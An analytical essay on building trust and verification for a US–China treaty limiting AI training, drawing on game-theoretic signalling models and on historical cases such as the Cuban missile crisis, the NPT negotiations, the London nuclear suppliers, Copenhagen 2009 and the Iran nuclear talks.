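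Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is honest about a cap on AI training at 0.4. A Chinese envoy then privately promises that his country will comply. Honest states would make this promise 90 percent of the time and cheating states 80 percent, because they lose almost nothing by making it. Among 100 such rivals, 36 of the 40 honest ones and 48 of the 60 cheating ones would make the promise. Only 36 of those 84 promises would be sincere, so Washington should raise its estimate to about 0.43.

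Now suppose the envoy offers to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. Honest states would do this 70 percent of the time and cheating states only 10 percent, because inspectors might catch them. Of the same 100 rivals, 28 honest states and 6 cheats make the offer, so trust should rise to 28/34, or about 0.82. A state that needs trust above 0.75 to sign would find the offer of inspections sufficient, but not the promise.

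Both results come from Bayes' theorem. If *t* is the starting trust, *h* the chance that an honest state sends the signal and *c* the chance that a cheating state does, the new level of trust is

*t* × *h* / (*t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *c*).

The gain in trust depends on how many times larger *h* is than *c*. For the promise, *h* is barely larger than *c*, and for the inspections it is seven times larger. Repeating the promise helps little. Thirteen such promises would raise trust from 0.4 to 0.75 if each were independent evidence, but a government that has lied once will probably tell the same lie again.

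A state can also learn from a rival's failure to offer inspections. If Beijing does not offer them, Washington should lower its estimate of the probability that Beijing is honest to about 0.18, since 54 of the 66 states that do not offer them are cheats. The other 12 are honest and may have secrets to protect.

### A smaller agreement as a test

An offer of inspections is a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of how such signals create trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

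In Kydd's model, two states first face a smaller agreement and then the main treaty. Each knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. They decide at the same time whether to keep the smaller agreement. After seeing what the other did, each makes the same choice about the main treaty. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into an experiment. The table gives their payoffs for the main treaty, multiplied by three to make whole numbers.

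| | Both keep it | Only the other state keeps it | Both break it | Only this state keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating state | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Let the stakes of the first agreement be *a* times those of the main treaty. A cheating state that keeps the first agreement to look honest gives up *a* whatever its partner does. In return, an honest partner will trust it with the main treaty, where it can take 3 instead of 1. That is a gain of 2 with probability *t*, so pretending is worthwhile only if *a* is below 2*t*.

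An honest state that keeps the first agreement gains *a* if its partner is honest and loses *a* if its partner cheats. It also expects to gain 2*t* later from a main treaty that both sides keep. It will therefore take the risk if *a* × (1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

When trust is 0.4, the first agreement separates honest states from cheats if its stakes are between 0.8 and 4 times those of the main treaty. When trust is 0.1, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25 times. Very distrustful states therefore need a small first agreement and have little room for error in choosing its size. More trusting states need a bigger one, because cheats gain more by deceiving a trusting partner.

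Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however low trust is at the start. He was responding to offensive realism, which holds that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. On that view, a friendly act is either so easy that a hostile state would copy it or so risky that a friendly state would avoid it. The incident channel announced in September 2026 could serve as a first step, but not if the governments use it only for accidents that both would readily admit.

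Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The software paired them at random, gave each the payoffs of an honest or a cheating player, and told them the odds that their partner was honest. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were.

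The players broadly behaved as Kydd's reasoning suggests. When the first-round stakes were lowest, honest players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was honest. At the highest stakes, honest players made nearly 85 percent of those moves, but few players dared to cooperate. Pairs of honest players cooperated in the second round most often after a first round with moderate stakes.

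But they cooperated far less often than the model predicts. Even at the best level of stakes, just over 40 percent of honest pairs reached mutual cooperation in the second round. With high initial trust the figure peaked at 54 percent, and with low trust 60 to 80 percent of honest pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. Some players were too pessimistic. Honest players who refused to cooperate when it was in their interest guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

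Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials may reason better than students. Officials may also have more at stake than students playing for a dollar a round, and more colleagues who will blame them for being naive.

*Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports another obstacle, found in survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals mostly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. If officials react in the same way, Chinese concessions on inspections would persuade American officials who already favour a treaty, but not the sceptics.

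### Giving the rival a damaging secret

These calculations assume that a leader risks almost nothing by making a private promise. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader who faces strong domestic opposition takes a real risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy can reveal the promise and expose the leader to punishment at home. The leader no longer fully controls this danger, which Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk". Her two cases are Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret Israeli-Palestinian talks in Norway.

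A leader who plans to break a secret promise should be more reluctant to risk its exposure than one who plans to keep it. In an invented example, keeping an agreement is worth 4 to a president, breaking it is worth 6, and exposure would reduce either payoff by 10. If she keeps the agreement, the other side has no wish to embarrass her, and the chance that the secret gets out anyway is 10 percent. If she breaks it, the chance that the other side publishes it is 90 percent. Her expected payoff is therefore 4 − 1 = 3 if she keeps the agreement and 6 − 9 = −3 if she breaks it. A rival who understands this has a reason to believe her promise.

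The argument weakens if the rival would hesitate to publish. If the probability of publication falls from 90 to 50 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is 6 − 5 = 1, so a president who could never honour the deal would still gain by making it. A rival may hesitate because publication would also embarrass its own leaders, or because it has no document to prove its story.

A rival also cannot use a secret assurance against a successor who had no part in it. Nixon privately told the Chinese that he meant to establish full diplomatic relations in his second term, but he resigned in 1974, and the two countries did not do so until 1979. An AI treaty would need to bind governments for much longer than one presidency.

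The risk may also be greater for one government than the other. If Beijing can more easily contain a scandal at home, it has more reason to believe an American assurance than Washington has to believe a Chinese one. And because such an assurance is believable only if people at home would be angry to learn of it, a government that gives one risks losing their trust to gain a rival's.

Reiter (2025) disputes the premise that states must tie their own hands to protect their interests, and argues that they design flexible policies instead. Governments may well want to give assurances they can later adjust, which makes those assurances less convincing.

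Secret acts can carry information. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, ask whether states can credibly show their intentions through covert action, which most earlier research had treated as uninformative. One of their examples is Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which was hidden from the American public but obvious to his opponents in the war. That was coercion, but a government could use the same approach to reassure a rival. It might quietly stop a large training run, knowing that the rival would see by satellite that the data centre was cooling down. The rival would see that the government had made a real sacrifice, and politicians at home would not know about it and so could not attack it. A state with few satellites might miss the signal altogether, so this approach is more useful for reassuring the state with better surveillance.

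*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that a state can take some reassurance from seeing no sign of hostile plans by a rival. To hide such plans, a government has to watch its staff and limit what they tell each other, which makes the plans harder to carry out. Apparent good behaviour is therefore more convincing when a government finds secrets hard to keep. By this reasoning, if no secret training programme has leaked from either the United States or China, that is stronger evidence that the United States has none. A government that tightens security to protect a treaty draft may also make its good behaviour less convincing.

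### The Jupiter missiles

A secret American promise helped end the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, but that the United States could not say so publicly. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and he did so within weeks. The Americans removed the last Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963.

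Parts of this case fit Yarhi-Milo's theory, though she did not use it as a test. Kennedy had given Moscow a secret that could have hurt him at home and in NATO, because he appeared to be trading away an ally's missiles under threat. His government kept the promise, and the Soviet government did not reveal it.

Other details fit less well. Khrushchev tried to put the understanding in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying that such a document might one day surface. Moscow evidently wanted more than a spoken assurance, and the Americans were trying to limit the damage the assurance could do them. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, recalls in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Robert Kennedy was also to warn that any Soviet mention of the assurance would void it. Until April, then, Khrushchev could not punish the president by revealing the promise without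 losing what he had been promised. If the president had broken the promise, Khrushchev could have revealed it without that loss, but he would have had no letter to prove it.

The promise may not have decided the outcome either. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), found that Khrushchev had resolved to withdraw the Soviet missiles before he heard of the offer. The promise was also easy to keep, because the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, and American submarines with Polaris missiles were about to replace them. States would be much more tempted to break a promise to stop developing the best AI systems.

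The secrecy also misled people outside the channel. Senior American officials told Congress early in 1963 that there had been no deal. For years many Americans believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down, which made compromise look less useful than it had been.

### Private words in the Berlin crisis

A single promise cannot show how governments usually react to private assurances. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) looked for patterns in how American officials reacted to Soviet signals, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. The Soviet Union was trying to force the United States, Britain and France out of West Berlin, and American officials had to judge whether it would fight.

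According to an April 2018 draft of their article, Katagiri and Min took private Soviet statements from 3,977 State Department documents, mainly cables from American diplomats in Moscow, Bonn and Berlin. They took public statements from 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, and American judgements from 3,726 White House papers. They also compiled a list of 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports. Of these, 81 involved stopping or detaining military convoys and transports, and the others included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

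The researchers split the documents into 300-word passages and read about 1,900 by hand, marking those that showed Soviet willingness to use force. A computer model learned which words distinguished the marked passages and classified the rest. The researchers then examined how each week's hostile acts, private threats and public threats related to the number of White House papers in which officials perceived Soviet resolve.

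Hostile acts had the largest effect on White House concern, followed by private threats and then public ones. In the draft's estimates for senior Soviet officials, one additional private threat eventually raised the number of White House papers expressing worry by 5 to 8 percent, and one additional hostile act raised it by 12 to 15 percent. The effect of a public threat was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min argue that private threats had more effect than public ones because the Soviets made so many public statements for different audiences, while a private message was meant for the Americans and was easier to interpret.

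This ranking contradicts the theory of audience costs, which predicts that public statements carry more weight than private ones. But the method shows only that threats and papers expressing worry tended to appear together. American diplomats sent the private threats directly to Washington in cables that required an answer, so a cable could lead to a White House paper without changing anyone's mind.

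Katagiri and Min also counted only threats and hostile acts, and promises may work differently. An official who believes a false threat may waste money on precautions or concede something needlessly, but one who believes a false promise may leave the country exposed. Officials therefore have reason to demand more evidence for a promise. They also learn fairly soon whether many threats were real. Khrushchev's first ultimatum on Berlin gave the West six months, and he had withdrawn it by May 1959. A promise not to train a forbidden AI system could be false for years before anyone noticed. The finding that private words are clearer than public ones may well apply to promises, since a private promise is also addressed to one listener, but clarity does not show that a promise is sincere.

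### When inspection exposes too much

Inspections could make an honest state's assurances more convincing than words alone, but honest states often refuse them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also be too dangerous to allow, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

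In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the work of UN weapons inspectors to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The Iraqi government was hiding things from the inspectors, but its complaint that they were helping its enemies had some basis.

The leading AI power would mainly fear theft. Inspectors who read its code or copied a finished model could take home in a day what had cost billions of dollars to develop. The trailing power would have more to fear from a simple count of its chips. A low number would show its rival that it could not keep up and so had little to bargain with. The count would also reveal how many restricted American chips had reached the country, and the chips' locations would help an attacker choose targets.

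The next table uses invented numbers. The treaty is worth 4 to each state before any loss from exposure. A state gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if caught, so inspectors must catch more than 40 percent of violations to make cheating unprofitable.

| Method of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Leader's loss from exposure | Follower's loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
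| Counting chips on site | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| Reading code and copying models | 90% | 8 | 6 |

Satellite images are harmless but catch too few cheats, and neither state would let inspectors read its code. The leading state would accept a count of chips because it would still gain 2 compared with having no treaty, but the trailing state would lose 1. If the trailing state refused, the leading state might conclude that it was planning to cheat, although an honest state facing the same loss would also refuse.

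The same fear makes an offer of inspections less informative. Suppose exposure is so dangerous that only 20 percent of honest states offer access, instead of 70 percent, while cheating states still do so 10 percent of the time. An offer then raises trust only from 0.4 to 0.57, and the lack of one lowers it only to 0.37, so Washington would be wrong to treat a Chinese refusal as an admission of cheating.

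### Checking an AI limit without seeing the system

A better method of inspection could reduce exposure without missing more violations. In the 1990s American, Russian and international experts tried this for nuclear inspections. They designed instruments that would measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether it held more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The inspector would learn nothing about the weapon's design. But both sides had to trust the instrument. The host might suspect a hidden transmitter, and the inspector might suspect that the host had rigged the light. The governments never put the system into use.

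Yonadav Shavit proposed a comparable approach for AI in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training a large model requires thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In his scheme, each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model it was training, in a form that an inspector could check later. The developer would keep a record of the training and use it to prove that the snapshots came from a permitted run. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a large secret stockpile. The scheme is meant to confirm how a model was trained while keeping the model and its data confidential.

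*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of verifying compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat several methods at once. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices, so a government that signed a treaty now would have to rely more on inspectors and intelligence.

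With chip-based methods, too, each side could suspect that the other had rigged the equipment. An American company designs most of the leading AI chips, so Beijing could suspect that a monitoring feature was also a means of spying or a remote off switch. Washington would have similar doubts about records from a Chinese company's chips. The two governments could design a separate device together and choose at random which copies to install and which to take apart. Their engineers could start on this before the diplomats agreed on any limit. This joint work might also serve as the first agreement in Kydd's model, if each side had to reveal something it would rather keep secret.

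Chip monitoring would also leave gaps, because it is better suited to catching a single enormous training run than to catching distillation.

### Intelligence that governments will not publish

Even with inspectors, much of the evidence of cheating would come from spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A government that holds such evidence may decide not to reveal it. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Publishing the evidence would help to punish the violator, but would also reveal how the violator was caught and allow it to adapt. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they withheld what they knew.

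During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy won a great deal of support by releasing photographs of the Soviet missiles. But in March 1963 the director of the CIA warned in a memorandum that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an international organisation can act as a "bank vault". A government gives it evidence in confidence, and the organisation uses the evidence without releasing it. Suppose American intelligence learned from an informant about a secret training run in a Chinese data centre. If Washington accused China publicly, it would gain 5 but lose the informant, who is worth 8, so it would say nothing. A confidential report to an inspection body might gain it only 4, because Beijing would face less public pressure. But if the chance of a leak from that body were 25 percent, the expected loss would fall to 2, and Washington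 would report the run. The body's inspectors could then ask to visit the site without saying why.

If the chance of a leak were 50 percent, Washington would gain nothing by reporting. The organisation's security therefore determines what governments will tell it. Carnegie and Carson studied war-crimes tribunals, trade disputes, nuclear proliferation and foreign investment, and concluded that organisations with good confidentiality systems obtain more of this information and increase cooperation. None of these cases involved AI, where the evidence might be a stolen model or a description of a dangerous capability.

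Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that the arrangement gives well-informed states more power, because they choose what to disclose. Washington could report a Chinese violation and stay silent about an American or allied one. Beijing could not answer an accusation it was not allowed to see, and states without a sizeable intelligence service would have to accept the organisation's word about both countries. To reduce this problem, the treaty could require inspectors to confirm any secret tip with their own evidence before accusing a state, and give the accused state the right to see and challenge that evidence.

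## Including states with less power or capability

If the United States and China wrote an AI treaty between themselves, some 190 other governments would have to decide whether to join it. Those governments could read what the two countries wanted from them, but not what the two had rejected or promised each other while drafting. Powerful states have presented other states with drafts written in private before, in talks on nuclear weapons, nuclear exports, climate change and Iran, and the other states did not always object.

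### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is openly unequal. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and every other member promises never to acquire any.

American and Soviet officials wrote the central articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in private. Timerbaev (1999), one of the Soviet negotiators, describes how the talks began in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. In the summer of 1966, an American diplomat in Geneva suggested wording to his Soviet counterpart "on a personal basis", so that either government could disown it. That autumn a small working group met in New York, usually in the hotel room of William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency. By Christmas it had almost settled Articles I and II, in which nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons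 and the others promise not to accept or build them.

The new wording closed off a joint NATO nuclear force, which West Germany had wanted and Washington had supported. The Americans had consulted Bonn closely on earlier drafts. But on 18 October 1966 Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, decided to show this one to Moscow first. Moser (1967), an official of the arms control agency, recorded Rusk's reasons in *Consultations with the FRG*. Rusk saw no use in stirring up the allies before he knew the Soviets were serious, and he considered nothing binding until the allies had been consulted. He did have the US ambassador to NATO explain the general principle to them, hoping to forewarn the Germans.

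Eight days later the West German ambassador went to the State Department to ask about "conflicting information" on the talks. According to Timerbaev, the acting Secretary of State told him that there would be no agreement without prior consultation. This was true only as Rusk meant it, since the Soviets were to see the wording first. *German Concern Over Draft NPT Text* (1966), an American record of a meeting, mentions that the new chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, called the ambassador home at the end of the year to brief him on the treaty. In February 1967 Kiesinger publicly accused the two superpowers of nuclear complicity. Moser conceded that if Bonn had a fair complaint, it rested on Rusk's October decision. He added that Washington's earlier support for German interests made the change look worse.

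Kiesinger's distrust also came from years of Soviet attacks and threats against his country. According to US Embassy Bonn's *Vice President's Visit III* (1967), in April he called the treaty a "serious problem" but did not think it politically unacceptable. It troubled him that the Soviet Union had co-written it. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he never approved the treaty, and West Germany signed it in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt replaced him.

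Washington also reassured its allies in writing. Alberque (2017) reprints their questions about the draft treaty and the American answers of April 1967, which allowed NATO's existing nuclear arrangements to continue. In 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating Article I of the treaty.

The draft became public on 24 August 1967, when the two governments submitted identical texts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC) in Geneva, which they jointly chaired. The committee's other members included eight non-aligned states, among them Mexico, Sweden, India and Brazil, but West Germany and Japan had no seats. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, Johnson (1967) tried to set aside the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He argued that the issue was now whether nations would stop a bad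 situation from getting worse, rather than whether some had nuclear weapons and others did not. In its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, dated the same day, the State Department asked American embassies across Africa, Asia and Latin America to seek support for the draft.

Other governments then had more than nine months to change it. The table draws on Timerbaev's account of the main results.

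| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 | States that pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transferring or acquiring weapons | Articles I and II | Unchanged | |
| Inspections | Left blank | International inspections that must not hamper industry | West Germany, Japan, Italy, Switzerland |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it | A duty on members to help exchange equipment, materials and knowledge | Mexico, Nigeria, Brazil, Romania |
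| Disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden and others |
| Regional nuclear-free zones | Mentioned in the preamble | A separate article | Mexico |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a majority decides on extension | Italy, West Germany, Switzerland |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | Sweden, Britain |

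By January 1968 the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty had grown from eight articles to eleven, as a delegate noted with satisfaction in the ENDC minutes. The other states had changed what they would receive and how long they would be bound, but their own promise remained as the co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, had written it. On disarmament, the co-chairs kept Mexico's general wording and cut its list of specific measures. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete steps within five years, and the Soviet Union refused. According to the minutes of another ENDC session, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the nuclear states would have a veto over amendments, but they kept it.

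Even so, the sponsors felt they had made concessions. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the "ransom" in nuclear assistance was getting somewhat out of control. Timerbaev is less willing to admit a concession on duration. He writes that the Italian proposals did not influence the co-chairs, but he also calls the 25-year term an uneasy compromise between nuclear and non-nuclear governments. The second statement fits the order of events better, because the co-chairs had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration until the Italians and Germans objected.

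The two sponsors also decided when to stop accepting amendments. The committee worked by consensus, but according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the chief Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, saw no problem in sending the treaty to the UN General Assembly without consensus. The Soviet Union then pressed for an Assembly session in April 1968 because it feared that non-nuclear states could cause problems for the treaty if the vote waited until August or September.

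On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India, Brazil and France. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and states continued to argue about disarmament at its review conferences. Three of the first five conferences (1980, 1990 and 1995) ended without a final document. The minutes of the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament record a delegate's prediction in the autumn of 1967 that states able to build nuclear weapons would withdraw unless the nuclear powers began to reduce their arsenals within a few years. The arms race continued, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Resentment of its unequal terms lasted for decades, but most governments evidently still preferred the treaty to having none.

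### The London suppliers, 1975–1978

The NPT promised its members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials for peaceful nuclear energy. Five years after it entered into force, the main exporters met in secret to restrict some of that exchange.

They were reacting to India, which had stayed outside the treaty and in May 1974 exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states over a large, well-publicised conference. He probably did so because a small meeting would be easier to manage.

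France, an important exporter that had not signed the NPT, hesitated because its diplomats feared that importing countries would accuse it of joining a cartel of nuclear "haves". The French foreign minister asked for decisions by consensus, no effect on existing contracts, and confidential meetings, and Kissinger agreed to all three. The confidentiality therefore helped protect France from its customers' accusations as well as protecting the bargaining.

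Officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, written to Kissinger, reports that the officials broadly agreed to make buyers promise not to use exports for nuclear explosives. By November they had written guidelines under which exporters would sell listed items only under international inspection and would show restraint in selling the technologies that can produce bomb material. Canada wanted inspectors to cover all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including any it had built itself. France refused, and the demand failed because the group needed consensus.

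No importing state had a seat or saw a draft. The importers reasonably suspected a cartel, since suppliers who agree on terms in private look like one. They could also point to the NPT, under which many of them had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for the technology that the suppliers were now restricting. The suppliers admitted seven more states in 1976, all of them European.

The secrecy bothered people in exporting countries too. Hansard's *Nuclear Material Suppliers London Meeting* records a minister describing the November 1976 meeting in a few sentences, and a member of the British Parliament then asking the government to lift the secrecy so that the group could win public support. At that meeting the suppliers had put off publishing their results, according to US Embassy London's *London Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting, November 11* (1976). They agreed to publish only in September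 1977, mainly to dispel fears of a "secret cartel", and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) released the guidelines in February 1978. Importers could then read the rules but still had no say in them.

The suppliers did not need the importers' consent, because they could refuse to sell. But George Vest, the American official who ran the project, warned Kissinger that the guidelines could not stop countries from developing the technology themselves. The guidelines also did not cover goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and in 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that Pakistan's procurement network was trying to buy such parts for its uranium centrifuges.

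But the group's worst problem was disagreement among its own members about the next steps, which stopped its meetings in 1978. They resumed only after the Gulf War had exposed the size of Iraq's nuclear programme. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues that the group became a working system only in the 1990s and links the delay to France. The terms that persuaded France to join, above all decision-making by consensus, also allowed it to keep the rules weak.

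### The Danish text, 2009

Denmark hosted and chaired the UN climate conference that opened in Copenhagen on 7 December 2009. Nearly every state took part, and the conference decided by consensus, so a few opponents could block a decision. Official working groups had spent two years producing long texts full of brackets, which marked wording that states had not agreed on.

Meanwhile, the Danish prime minister's office prepared a shorter text and discussed it with selected governments, including some large developing countries, at an informal meeting about a week before the conference. On the second day of the conference, The Guardian published a version dated 27 November, so most delegations first read the host's draft in a newspaper.

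The draft proposed halving global emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, with rich countries cutting theirs by 80 percent. Developing countries, except the poorest, would commit to action of their own. The Guardian reported that the draft offered about $10 billion a year in early finance, tied the money to what poor countries did about emissions, and weakened the UN's control over the funds.

The two emissions targets also implied a limit on developing countries that the draft did not state. Suppose that rich and developing countries had each emitted 50 units in 1990. Halving the total would leave 50 units, and rich countries would use 10 of them after their cut. Developing countries would have the other 40, less than they emitted in 1990, although their populations and economies had grown a great deal since then. According to The Guardian, developing countries' analysts calculated that the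 draft would allow people in rich countries to emit almost twice as much carbon each as people in poor ones.

Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the bloc of some 130 developing countries, denounced the draft but said the bloc would not walk out. The Danes replied that it was only a working paper. The critics also had a private text, a rival draft that China, India, Brazil and South Africa had written when they met in Beijing in late November.

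The leak did its clearest damage a week later, on 16 December, when the official groups were deadlocked and heads of government were arriving. The Danish chair wanted to propose a compromise, as chairs are expected to do, but several developing countries refused to consider any text from outside the official groups, and the Danes had to drop the idea.

On the last day, leaders of fewer than 30 countries worked on a short political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, and President Obama settled the final points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The accord promised poor countries close to $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. Most delegations first saw it that night. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

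People who were there disagree about how much the Danish text had to do with this. Yvo de Boer, the head of the UN climate secretariat, told colleagues afterwards that it had destroyed two years of work at a stroke. He had tried to prevent it, so the result vindicated him. Mark Lynas, who sat in the leaders' meeting with the delegation of the Maldives, blamed China in *How do I know China wrecked the Copenhagen deal? I was in the room* (2009). According to Lynas, the Chinese insisted on removing even the 80 percent target that the rich countries had set for themselves. This baffled him, but China may have objected because anyone could have subtracted the rich countries' target from the global one to work out what was left for China and the rest. Obama could not promise deeper American cuts because the Senate had not passed a climate law. Both obstacles would have existed without the Danish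 text.

The next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, is the closest thing to a test. The Mexican hosts repeatedly promised that there was no hidden text and kept their small meetings open to other delegations. The conference then adopted most of the accord's main terms, over Bolivia's objection. This suggests that many governments had objected to the way the accord was made at least as much as to its terms. But governments had also had a year to consider the accord, most had endorsed it by then, and expectations for Cancún were low. The chair probably lost its authority because of the Danish text, but the text is much less likely to have prevented a binding treaty, because none was close.

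### Oman, Geneva and the inspectors' papers

The secret talks on Iran's nuclear programme left out even major powers. Iran was formally negotiating with six states: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. From July 2012, American and Iranian officials also met secretly in Oman, and they met often after Iran elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013. American officials told the other five states only that autumn. The public learned of the secret talks on 24 November, the day the states concluded their interim agreement.

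By early November the Americans and Iranians had a nearly complete draft, which the Americans brought to the formal talks in Geneva. Foreign ministers flew in, apparently expecting to sign. On 9 November the French minister, Laurent Fabius, said on the radio that France would not take part in a fool's game. He objected to the terms on the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent. The meeting ended that night without an agreement.

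John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, then said that the six powers had agreed on a text and that Iran had been unable to accept it. His Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, publicly asked whether it was Iran that had gutted more than half of the American draft. When a state negotiates privately with one member of a group, that member may be unable to get the others to agree, and Zarif seems to have felt that this had happened to him.

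Two weeks later all seven states agreed. Iran promised not to fuel the Arak reactor or install its remaining major components, and to dilute or convert its 20 percent uranium. It is hard to tell how much France won, because both subjects had been under discussion from the start. But France had a veto, its experts had followed the issues for years, and only five governments had to catch up with the draft. Israel and the Gulf states had no seat in the talks and no comparable chance to change the text, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the agreement a historic mistake.

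A second dispute over confidentiality followed the final agreement of July 2015. On the day the states concluded it, Iran and the IAEA also agreed on how inspectors would investigate Iran's suspected past weapons work, including at a military site called Parchin. The details were in separate arrangements that the agency kept confidential, as it normally does. A US law passed that spring required the president to send Congress the agreement and everything connected with it. The administration said its experts had been briefed but it did not have the documents.

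Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, both Republicans, heard about the arrangements from IAEA officials in Vienna and called them secret side deals. In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft, under which Iranians would take the samples at Parchin themselves. The IAEA called such reports a misrepresentation. In September it confirmed that Iranians had taken samples under its monitoring. The procedure may have been sound, but members of Congress first heard of it from a leak and a press release by an opponent of the deal.

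The agency had a good reason for its rule, since a government is more willing to let inspectors into a military site if they will not publish how they work there. But the rule meant that legislators in the strongest state in the talks had to judge a bargain without seeing all of it, as Tuvalu had in Copenhagen. Opponents failed to block the agreement that September. The United States left it in 2018, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists the administration's reasons as weak limits on the nuclear programme and none on missiles or Iran's regional role. Critics also doubted the verification, and the confidential arrangements had given them an example to cite, though these were probably not what motivated them.

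### What made the difference

| | Time between seeing the text and deciding | What others could change | Did the drafters need their consent? | What others gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | More than nine months | Most articles, but not the central ban | Yes, from states able to build weapons | Energy assistance, a promise on disarmament, reviews |
| London guidelines | None; published two years later | Nothing | No | Nothing |
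| Copenhagen Accord | A few hours | Nothing | Yes, because of the consensus rule | Large promises of money |
| Iran interim agreement | About two weeks | Specific nuclear limits | Yes, from each of the six powers | Terms closer to their own demands |

Compensation won less support than one might expect. The Copenhagen Accord offered weaker states far more money than any of the other texts, and the conference still did not adopt it. France received no payment in 2013 but agreed in two weeks because it could change the terms it disliked. Time helped when governments could use it to change the text. Mexico was able to move disarmament from the preamble into an article in nine months, but spending that time on a finished text would only have prolonged the argument.

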